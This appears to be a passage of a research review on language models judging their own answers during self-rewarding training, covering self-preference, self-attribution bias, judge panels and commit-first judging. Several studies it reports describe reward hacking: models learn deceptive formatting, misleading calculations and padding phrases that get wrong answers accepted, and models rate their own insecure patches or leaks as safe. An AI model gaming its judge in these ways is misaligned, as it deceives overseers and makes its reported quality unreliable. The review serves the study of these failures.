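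1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The model being trained writes four answers to each prompt.
3. In a separate prompt, the same model scores each answer out of 5. It does this three times, and the trainer averages the scores.
4. The trainer pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and discards the pair if they tie.
5. The trainer applies DPO, the preference method described earlier, to these pairs.

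The model can't directly raise its reward by writing 5 every time. DPO trains on the text of the answers, not the scores, so giving a high score doesn't train the model to give more high scores. If every answer gets a 5, they tie in the ranking and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Ranking doesn't remove errors that favour some answers over others. For example, if the judge gives every answer one point too many, and long answers a further point, the ranking will still favour long answers.

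| Answer | True value | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A, short | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| B, long | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| C, short | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| D, short | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Adding one point to every answer's score doesn't change the ranking. The extra point for length moves B ahead of A, so the trainer pairs B with D. B is better than D, so the model learns something useful from this pair, but it also learns to write longer answers. The bias matters more as the real differences in quality shrink. If a later round produces a short answer worth 3.0 and a long one worth 2.6, the judge scores them 4.0 and 4.6, and training favours the worse answer.

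Yuan and colleagues reported that their model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44% over three versions. The average length of its answers also more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552, which they acknowledge may have contributed to the gains. They saw the same trend in performance when they compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, fell from 60.27% to 57.70% between the first version and the third. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that such methods do poorly in mathematics.

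The model also seemed to become a better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although it received no further judging examples. That test used answers written by people, so it doesn't show how well the model judged answers that training had selected for their appeal to it. Agreement also depended heavily on the wording of the scoring prompt. Before any training on judging, the model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs with the prompt the team chose, but on only 26.6% with an alternative. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their method leads to reward hacking. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes the method as the first widely noted training loop that was truly recursive, and as the origin of the typical failure of such loops.

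### Verdicts of correct or incorrect

When answers are either right or wrong, the judge can mark them correct or incorrect instead of scoring them. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improvement*, called this approach RLSR. They used a frozen copy of Qwen 2.5 7B to judge the same model as it trained. They gave the judge only the question and the final answer, so nothing else in the model's response could influence the verdict. Training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), so if the judge had accepted everything, every answer would have had an advantage of zero and the model would have learned nothing.

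The approach relies on answers being easier to check than to find. In the puzzle Countdown, for example, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. If the target is 19, (7 × 3) − 2 is quick to verify. The team tried four judging prompts. At first the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every prompt. Later in training, the model used deceptive formatting and misleading calculations to get wrong answers accepted under three of the four. The judge kept rejecting such answers only under the most explicit prompt. With that prompt, the model improved by about 20% over its starting point, as much as when a program checked the answers.

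A model can improve even when its judge makes mistakes. On simple integration problems, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, yet the model kept improving. A model that had generated its own practice problems and judged its own answers reached 43% on the MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam, a gain of 8%. Simonds and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which scored only 42% on the exam, judge a stronger model, whose score rose from 50% to 67%. This is plausible because an integral is easier to check than to find, since differentiating a correct answer gives back the original function.

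*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that rewarding wrong answers does more damage than failing to reward right ones. This is probably because a rewarded wrong answer becomes more common, so the judge makes the same mistake more often in the next round.

A frozen judge can't adapt when the model finds its weak points, but letting the judge change along with the model doesn't solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base judge its own answers with its current weights. The reward was the log probability that it would reply "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Only the answer's text entered the update, so the model couldn't earn reward directly by learning to say yes. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching a model trained on the true answers.

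When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model's solutions filled with repetitions of the final answer and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three other models as judges and averaging their verdicts didn't prevent the collapse. Zhou also found that self-play makes wrong answers more convincing. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports a similar late decline when the reward comes from majority votes.

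A small amount of outside information helped far more than extra judges. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answer in 10% of cases, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness, although they didn't test this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward checks, similarly concludes that errors in a reward become systematic without an independent reference, and that occasional outside verification closes most of the gap.

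### Preferences that need no judge

Some methods produce two answers in ways that should make one better, instead of asking which is better. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. The Proposer writes a question and a hint, and the Generator answers the question once with the hint and once without. DPO then trains the Generator to prefer the hinted answer, so that it learns to answer that way without the hint.

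To find useful questions, the trainer rewards the Proposer for hints that make the Generator's unaided answer look less likely. The measure, called Hint-δ, averages a difference over every token of that answer:

δ = average of (log probability without the hint − log probability with the hint)

If the hint lowers every token's probability from 0.50 to 0.40, δ is ln(0.50/0.40), or about 0.22. An easy question or an empty hint should barely change the probabilities and so receive almost no reward.

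The Proposer writes the hint that determines its own reward, so Huang and colleagues had to block some shortcuts. They penalised hints longer than 200 characters and questions that resembled others in the same batch. To train the Generator, they kept only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because a hint with a high δ may give away the answer.

After two rounds of G-Zero, the average score on seven measures of conversation, instruction following and mathematics rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Zero, an earlier method based on majority votes, lowered both averages, though it did better than G-Zero on the two mathematics tests with the Qwen model.

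G-Zero's labels can be wrong even though it has no judge to fool. Hint-δ measures how much a hint changes the Generator's answer, not whether it improves the answer. A misleading hint could therefore score well, and the trainer would then label the worse answer as better. Nothing later in the loop would reveal the mistake. The method's mathematical guarantee bounds the Generator's shortfall, but that bound grows with the amount of error in the labels.

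In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) kept a judge but trained it on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced. They warn that a judge trained on pairs it labelled itself may reinforce its own biases. In their system, a Challenger writes hard tasks, a Solver answers them and a Judge scores the answers. The Judge learns to prefer the Solver's answer to the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering. It also learns to prefer an answer built from solved subtasks to one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

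J-Zero beat earlier methods by an average of 4.2 points on eleven benchmarks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on three without. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the other methods declined after two. However, Chu and colleagues started the Judge from an existing reward model, and their rules for ordering the pairs usually hold, but not always. An answer assembled from subtasks may be longer and more elaborate without being more correct, and the Judge could learn to reward length and elaboration. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* identifies the most consequential open question about these methods as whether training the verifier this way escapes the circularity or just moves it elsewhere.

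### Limiting what the self-judgment can change

A more cautious design uses an outside test to determine whether an answer succeeded and the model's own judgment only for finer distinctions. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, applied this design to models that fix software bugs. Each attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The model then compares pairs of its failed attempts at the same bug and picks the one in each pair that made more progress. These comparisons can raise or lower a failed attempt's reward by at most 0.15, so a failed attempt can never outscore one that passed.

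With this method, Qwen3-14B solved 34.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 32.1% when it trained on test results alone. In a shorter comparison, the method reached 33.2% against 31.0% for tests alone. Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%, so the gain depended on the content of the rankings. However, the judge had the advantage of seeing a correct fix for each bug, which the model didn't see while working.

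The limit of 0.15 also protects less than it seems to. When every attempt at a bug fails, the model's own preferences are the only source of differences in reward. A trainer that divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would scale those small differences up to the size of the differences between passing and failing attempts. The self-judgment would then have the most influence on the bugs that the model can't yet fix.

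## Judges that see the answer before forming their own

A judge without an answer key can check an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing results. It can also read the answer and look for mistakes. Reading takes less work, but it misses any mistake that looks right.

In the 2023 test where GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve, Zheng and colleagues also told it to solve each problem before grading. This reduced the errors from 14 in 20 trials to 6, but in many cases GPT-4's solution repeated exactly the mistake in the answers it was grading. The errors fell to 3 when GPT-4 was given a reference solution that it had written in a separate prompt, without seeing those answers.

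Judges also tend to be generous when they have no reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that these judges' scores bunch near the top of the scale, because most responses seem strong when a judge sees them on their own. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that a judge can sometimes approve even text with no content.

### Training a model to convince its judge

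To see what happens when a model trains on such verdicts, Zhou used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the word problems in GSM8K. The model judged its own answers, and each round of training had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference answer. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
3. The trainer pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question.
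4. The trainer applies DPO to the pairs.

The held-out check used 1,319 other questions. A program compared the model's final answers with the known solutions, which are single numbers, so the comparison needed no judgment.

Zhou also deliberately made the model worse at the task by requiring short, fixed-format replies and switching off its extended reasoning, which held its accuracy to about 0.21. With reasoning on, it scored 0.84 on a related set of problems. This let Zhou vary how often the model was wrong while keeping the type of problem and the judge the same.

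After two rounds, the judge approved 94% of the answers, up from 72%, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%, so most of the answers it approved were wrong. In runs of five rounds, the approval rate stayed near 90% and accuracy still showed no clear change.

### The gap and its ceiling

The formula for the judge–truth gap comes from splitting the pass rate into the right answers that the judge accepts and the wrong ones. The false-negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects:

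pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected about 3.6% of right ones. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. In the run with the least inflation, training raised the share of wrong answers accepted to 90.6% and barely changed the share of right answers rejected, for a gap of about 0.72. The gap averaged 0.735 over the three runs.

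The gap reaches its maximum, 1 − accuracy, when the judge accepts everything. In several settings, Zhou compared this maximum, calculated from accuracy before training, with the gap after training.

| Setting | Starting accuracy | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short replies | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, short replies | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, full reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
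| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Zhou calls the ceiling falsifiable, but the gap could exceed it only if training lowered accuracy below where it started. The gap's size relative to the ceiling is more informative. The gap reached over 90% of the ceiling when the model was usually wrong, but stayed well below the ceiling when the model was usually right.

The ceiling depends on how often a particular model is wrong, not on how hard the questions are in general. On difficult competition problems, Qwen3-4B with full reasoning got 64% right, and the gap before training was only 0.086. Starting with a strict judge didn't guarantee a small gap. Of the four model sizes Zhou tested, the 8B model began with the lowest false-positive rate, 0.44, but after training the same frozen judge accepted 93% of the model's wrong answers.

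### Better answers or more convincing ones

To test whether the judge or the training method, DPO, caused the inflation, Zhou kept DPO and the data but rewarded exact matches with the known solutions. The gap then moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdict, not from DPO.

Even with a perfect reward, the restricted model could hardly improve its accuracy, so convincing the judge was almost the only way for it to earn more reward. By contrast, the model that Rentschler and Roberts trained on its own verdicts learned to solve most of the problems before its reward and accuracy diverged. Zhou's experiment shows that training can produce convincing errors, but this probably happens more slowly when a model still has a lot to learn.

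Zhou used a frozen copy of the original judge to grade wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the increase didn't come from the judge becoming more lenient during training. The number of wrong answers had barely changed. The later wrong answers that it accepted were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

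### Other judges accept the same errors

If the model had only learned the quirks of its own judge, a different judge should have caught the errors. Zhou gave the same answers to judges from other families of models and to larger Qwen models, none of which had taken part in the training. These are the false-positive rates from the run with the least inflation:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
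|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Requiring judges from three model families to agree still let through 55% of them, and the average over three runs was 65%. When this three-judge panel supplied the training reward, the share of the model's wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the reward rose from 56% to 85%.

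A judge from another family does help with ordinary answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the invented example from the start of the report, the judge accepted 27 right answers and 35 wrong ones from a model with 0.30 accuracy, so the judge's verifier gain is 27/62 − 0.30, or about 0.14.

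Gains were largest when the judge and the model came from different families and smallest when a model checked its own work. Judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the model's. Lu and colleagues also found that training Qwen models to reason made them worse at checking their own answers but better at checking answers from other families. One possible reason is that such models already check their work as they go, as Qwen3 did in 96% of its solutions, leaving fewer errors for another check to find.

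Nobody had trained the models in that study to satisfy the judges. When Zhou trained Qwen3-4B against a Llama judge, the gap reached 0.40, compared with 0.61 on the same questions when Qwen judged itself, so using a judge from a different model family removed only about a third of the inflation.

### Why adding judges doesn't remove the errors

Zhou's explanation is that the judges all respond to how convincing an answer looks. In an invented example, half of a model's wrong answers look clumsy and half look convincing. Each of three judges accepts 20% of the clumsy ones and 90% of the convincing ones, or 55% overall. If the judges' errors were unrelated, all three would accept a wrong answer 0.55³, or 17%, of the time. But because they all favor convincing answers, all three accept 0.2³ of the clumsy ones and 0.9³ of the convincing ones, which averages 37%. If training then makes every wrong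 answer convincing, all three accept 73% of them.

Zhou proved a general version of this for any rule for combining verdicts in which an extra vote to accept can't turn an approval into a rejection, such as majority voting or requiring unanimity. Under these rules, the chance of approving a wrong answer never falls as the answer becomes more convincing. If every judge is nearly certain to accept the most convincing errors, the panel is nearly certain to accept them too.

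The proof assumes that making a wrong answer more convincing never makes a judge less likely to accept it, and that the verdicts are otherwise independent. The conclusion that a panel can't catch the most convincing errors also requires every judge to accept them. If one judge rejected 90% of them, a panel that had to agree unanimously to accept an answer would let through at most 10%.

The measurements partly support the shared-signal account. After training, the three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers (55%), while judges with the same false-positive rates but independent errors would have accepted about 497 (47%). The difference is modest, so most of the panel's failure came from training raising all three judges' error rates at once.

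Other studies find that judges' errors overlap more on answers not optimized to please a judge. They express this overlap as an effective number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open models, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56 on a standard set of preference pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

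Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the effective number of votes above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

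Adding different kinds of judges can increase the effective number of judges, but it doesn't always improve accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six frontier models, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok.

Shared errors are also hard to detect without known answers. Methods that estimate judges' accuracy from how often they agree typically assume independent errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this assumption fails exactly when models share errors. Contradictions are better evidence of error, because a model that accepts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. But a model can also be wrong without contradicting itself.

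### Selection without training, and a second model family

Convincing errors can also come to make up most of the chosen answers without any training, if developers generate many answers and keep the one the judge likes best. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, with its normal reasoning on, and then judge them. Hidden tests determined which programs worked. With one program per problem, the gap between the judge's approval and the test results was 0.20. When the judge picked from 16, the gap grew to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

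Qwen3-8B judged the same programs better, but its gap still reached 0.38. The gap also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With a strict prompt, a Llama judge approved fewer of the chosen programs than actually worked, giving a gap of −0.11. With a lenient prompt, the gap on the same programs was +0.72.

Zhou then repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, using five random seeds. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no significant change in accuracy, and the gap between the two grew from 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63. In the other two runs, neither the pass rate nor the false-positive rate rose. All five runs started from the same model, so chance during training determined whether the model found the errors that convinced the judge.

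Gemma's answers also became longer in the three inflated runs, and about 40% of them hit the length limit. Qwen's accepted errors had become shorter, so length alone is not a reliable warning sign.

### Committing to an answer first

Telling the judge to work out the answer for itself was not enough in Zhou's experiment. The judge's ordinary prompt already told it to solve the problem independently. A stronger "recompute" prompt told it to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if it was uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers.

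Commit-first judging makes the judge write its own final answer before it compares answers. The judge can then accept the answer it is grading only if the two match. This reduced the false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012, even though the answer being graded remained in the prompt. The judge's own answer was right 97% of the time. With the same method, a Llama judge had a false-positive rate of 0.035.

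In the stricter version, which Zhou calls blind solving, the judge never sees the other answer. On the full test set, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers both before and after the self-play training, and 97% of right ones.

These rates are low because the judge accepts a wrong answer only when its own answer matches, which means the judge is wrong too. The false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the judge's own error rate on the problems the model got wrong. The Qwen judge solved 93% of those problems, so its false-positive rate could be at most 7%. The actual rate was lower because when both were wrong, their answers usually differed.

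The bound can also be used to test whether a judge is working independently. The recompute prompt's rate of 0.719 was ten times the bound, so the answer the judge was shown must have influenced its verdicts. Zhou calculates that if the judge solved the problem and compared answers as instructed, at least 1.2 bits of information passed from that answer into its supposedly independent solution.

Reasoning before a verdict doesn't make a judge independent if it has already read the answer. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained judges to write out their reasoning before answering "Yes" or "No". In one GSM8K problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, and the solution counted only $10 for both. A conventional reward model scored this solution 0.999, while the reasoning judge scored it 0.0015. When such a judge picked the best of several solutions from a fixed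 model, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. But the judge read each solution before it began to reason, so it could repeat a convincing mistake in its own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it against a model trained to pass it.

When Zhou used blind solving as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy stayed about the same because the model couldn't improve, even with a sound reward. In three Gemma runs, a Qwen blind solver kept the false-positive rate at around 0.005. One of those three seeds hadn't inflated with the ordinary judge either, so only the other two show that blind solving prevented inflation. The blind solver could also reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256, which may explain some of the difference.

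### Weak judges and shared mistakes

Committing to a solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In the programming experiment, it reduced Qwen3-8B's gap from 0.38 to 0.23 but increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose solutions were mostly wrong. Correct programs can also look completely different, so the judge had to decide whether two programs were equivalent, and the bound for exact matches no longer applied.

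Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of twelve rounds, and the best two carried over to the next round. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged it using the recommended settings of a popular evaluation package. Gozel counted a program as a judging failure if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests.

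One task was to merge ranges of numbers that touch or overlap. The winning program also merged ranges that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge found the faulty line, described what it did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Across two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs were failures of this kind, compared with none under commit-first judging.

On another task, reading durations written as text, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed input. Having the judge commit to its solution first increased the failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run, the programs scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as the judge's own solution, while the evaluation reported 0.99. Nothing in the training process would have revealed this, because the reward came from the judge that had made the mistake.

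Gozel recommends having the judge attempt the tasks beforehand and checking its solutions with hidden tests, which cost about 15 pence for Opus. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts, which correctly predicted the trouble there. It solved the range-merging task only once in three attempts, so its perfect result as a judge there probably needed some luck. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper judge, solved the range-merging task every time and approved only 4 faulty programs even without committing first, so the more capable model isn't always the better judge for a particular task.

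Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, also examined the default judging prompts in eight widely used evaluation packages. None of the 24 relevant prompts used commit-first judging. Nine instructed the judge to work through the problem with the answer already in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's test.

A capable judge can still fail if it gets the same problems wrong as the model it grades. Suppose a judge can solve 90 problems out of 100, and the model gets 20 wrong, including all 10 that the judge can't solve. The judge can solve only half of those 20, so its false-positive rate could be as high as 0.5, not 0.1. The rate depends on how often the two give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. That figure would probably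 be lower for problems with many possible wrong answers.

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems that the model got wrong, largely because the model had to answer without extended reasoning. Zhou's main result therefore applies less to a model that is already reasoning as well as it can. Such a model would get the harder problems wrong both when answering and when judging, so commit-first judging would offer the least protection on the problems where the model most needs to improve.

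### Running checks, and tasks without a single answer

Judges can get evidence from outside their own reasoning by running code. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a task to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 O's. A judge that only read the two candidates counted 23 and 20 O's and chose the second. A judge that ran a short program counted 58 and 60, found lower-case text in the second candidate and chose the first.

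Letting a Qwen3 judge use code without extra training improved its accuracy by less than 1% or made it worse. Xu and colleagues had to train it on about 26,000 comparisons, rewarding it for correct verdicts and working code. The trained judge was 3.9 to 6.7 percentage points better than a text-only judge at picking solutions to hard mathematics and programming problems. A version trained without code did slightly better on conversation and safety, where there is less to compute. A program also checks only what the judge writes it to check, so if the judge misunderstands the task, the program can run correctly but test the wrong thing.

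Many tasks have no single correct answer. A judge that wrote its own essay before grading someone else's would learn little from finding that the two differed. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference answer helps a judge when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. In a test where answers could match the reference, it raised the judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers, from 0.645 to 0.919. With summaries, the reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. Zhou suggests that for tasks with many acceptable answers, a judge could commit to grading criteria or runnable tests before it reads the answer, but hasn't tried it. Debate, in which an opposing model can point out errors, is another untested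 option.

Asking a more specific question may also help. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges read explanations of why a system had denied someone's request. Asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings were little better than chance at separating explanations that would help the person get approval from ones that wouldn't. The judges also rated whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. With this question, GPT-6 Luna ranked a useful explanation above a useless one 97% of the time and Gemma-4-31B did so 92% of the time, but Qwen3.8-27B did so only 67% of the time. None of the explanations came from a model trained to satisfy these judges, so it is still unknown whether the more specific question would work on explanations from such a model.

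## Models reviewing work they have just produced

Models often check their own work in the same conversation where they did it. Coding agents review their own patches this way, and some training methods turn a model's self-corrected drafts into training data. Three things can distort such a review. A model may rate text it generated above text from others (self-preference). It may rate an action more leniently when the conversation presents the action as its own (self-attribution bias). And when it repeatedly critiques and revises the same work, its scores can drift from the work's real quality.

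### Bias or better answers

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. The same year, Wataoka and colleagues proposed that familiarity causes this preference. They found that judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge would have been likely to write itself. A model's own output has low perplexity for that model almost by definition, so a judge could favour its own text without recognising it.

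A model's preference for its own answers isn't a bias if those answers are better. Early studies mostly used tasks such as summarising, where nobody could say for certain which answer was better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming instead. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the team looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

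Strong models were usually right to prefer their own answers. When Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because the model is seldom wrong. Suppose it wrote the right answer in 90 of 100 pairs, and chose its own answer in all 90 of those and in 8 of the other 10. It would be right in 92% of the cases where it chose its own answer (90 out of 98), but it would have caught only 2 of its 10 errors. A trainer who used these verdicts would reward the other 8 errors.

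But a judge that got a problem wrong may be bad at grading anyone's answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On mathematics problems it had failed, Qwen2.5-72B put a 54% probability on its own wrong answer being better than the right one, compared with 34% for other models' wrong answers. Only the difference of 20 percentage points can count as self-preference, and it comes from just 20 questions.

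Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, and on average only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. On the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' work, GPT-4 was less likely to favour its own inferior summary than another model's. The larger Qwen models still favoured themselves on several tasks.

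When a judge accepts its own error, the reason makes little difference to training, because the error is rewarded whether the judge favours its own work or can't solve the problem. The reason does affect the remedy. Disguising who wrote an answer might help a judge that favours its own style, but not one that can't solve the problem.

### Clear criteria and matters of taste

Clear criteria don't remove the preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge whether outputs met requirements that a program could also check, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. On the software tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed outputs as those of unrelated models.

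That ratio makes the bias look larger than it is. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so it rarely passed other models' failures, and dividing by such a small rate gives a large ratio. A model that fails a test because it misread the task may also misread it as a judge, which would be a repeated mistake rather than favouritism. On the simpler writing requirements, all but one judge favoured its own work, but the effect was statistically significant for only two. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

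Recent models also favour their own answers where no answer key exists. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. All eight models did this, even those whose answers ranked near the bottom. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by only about 0.09 positions.

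Comparing how a model and other judges rank the same answer rules out the possibility that the model ranks itself highly just because it writes well, but it doesn't show that the model's ranking is wrong. A model that favors caution in medicine will probably write cautious answers and also rank them highly, and without an answer key nobody can tell whether its rankings or the other judges' are better.

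Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to separate taste from writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated their own and one another's selections, so the judges had no prose to read. The models had consistent tastes. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average, but judges tended to agree about which selections were good. Chae and colleagues found no self-preference after adjusting for that agreement and for how strict each judge was, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores.

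This suggests that style or familiar wording accounts for some of what other studies measure, although choosing story elements is very different from answering medical questions.

### The same action in another part of the conversation

Self-attribution bias concerns a single piece of work, so neither its quality nor its style can explain the difference in ratings. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code patches and other actions in three formats:

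- **Fresh context:** a new conversation begins, and the user's message contains the action and asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.

In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The project's own tests determined which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that rates at random scores 0.5, and one that always rates working patches above failing ones scores 1.

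| Who rates GPT-5's patches | Format | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Fresh context | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Same turn | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | Previous turn | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Same turn | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Previous turn | 0.99 |

GPT-5 put about 1 in 100 pairs of working and failing patches in the wrong order when it rated its patches in a fresh context, and about 11 in 100 when it rated them in the reply that produced them. The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones.

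The bias also affected ratings of risk. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented it as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

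Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect on its ratings. In a fresh context, average ratings of the same insecure patches typically differed by less than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. Chae and colleagues found a slightly larger effect when they labelled story selections "your own selection" or "another language model". Judges scored those with the first label about 0.4 points higher on a 7-point scale, equivalent to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, regardless of who had made them. Labels may matter more for stories, where judges have less evidence to judge by.

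Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason reduced the bias in some cases but not others. Where it did, the longer reasoning may have put more distance between the model and its original action. Evidence on whether reasoning reduces self-preference is also mixed. Chen and colleagues found that models were less likely to favour their own wrong answers when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues used a stricter control and found that the benefit was inconsistent, with some Qwen models favouring themselves more.

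### Why fixed examples overrate self-review

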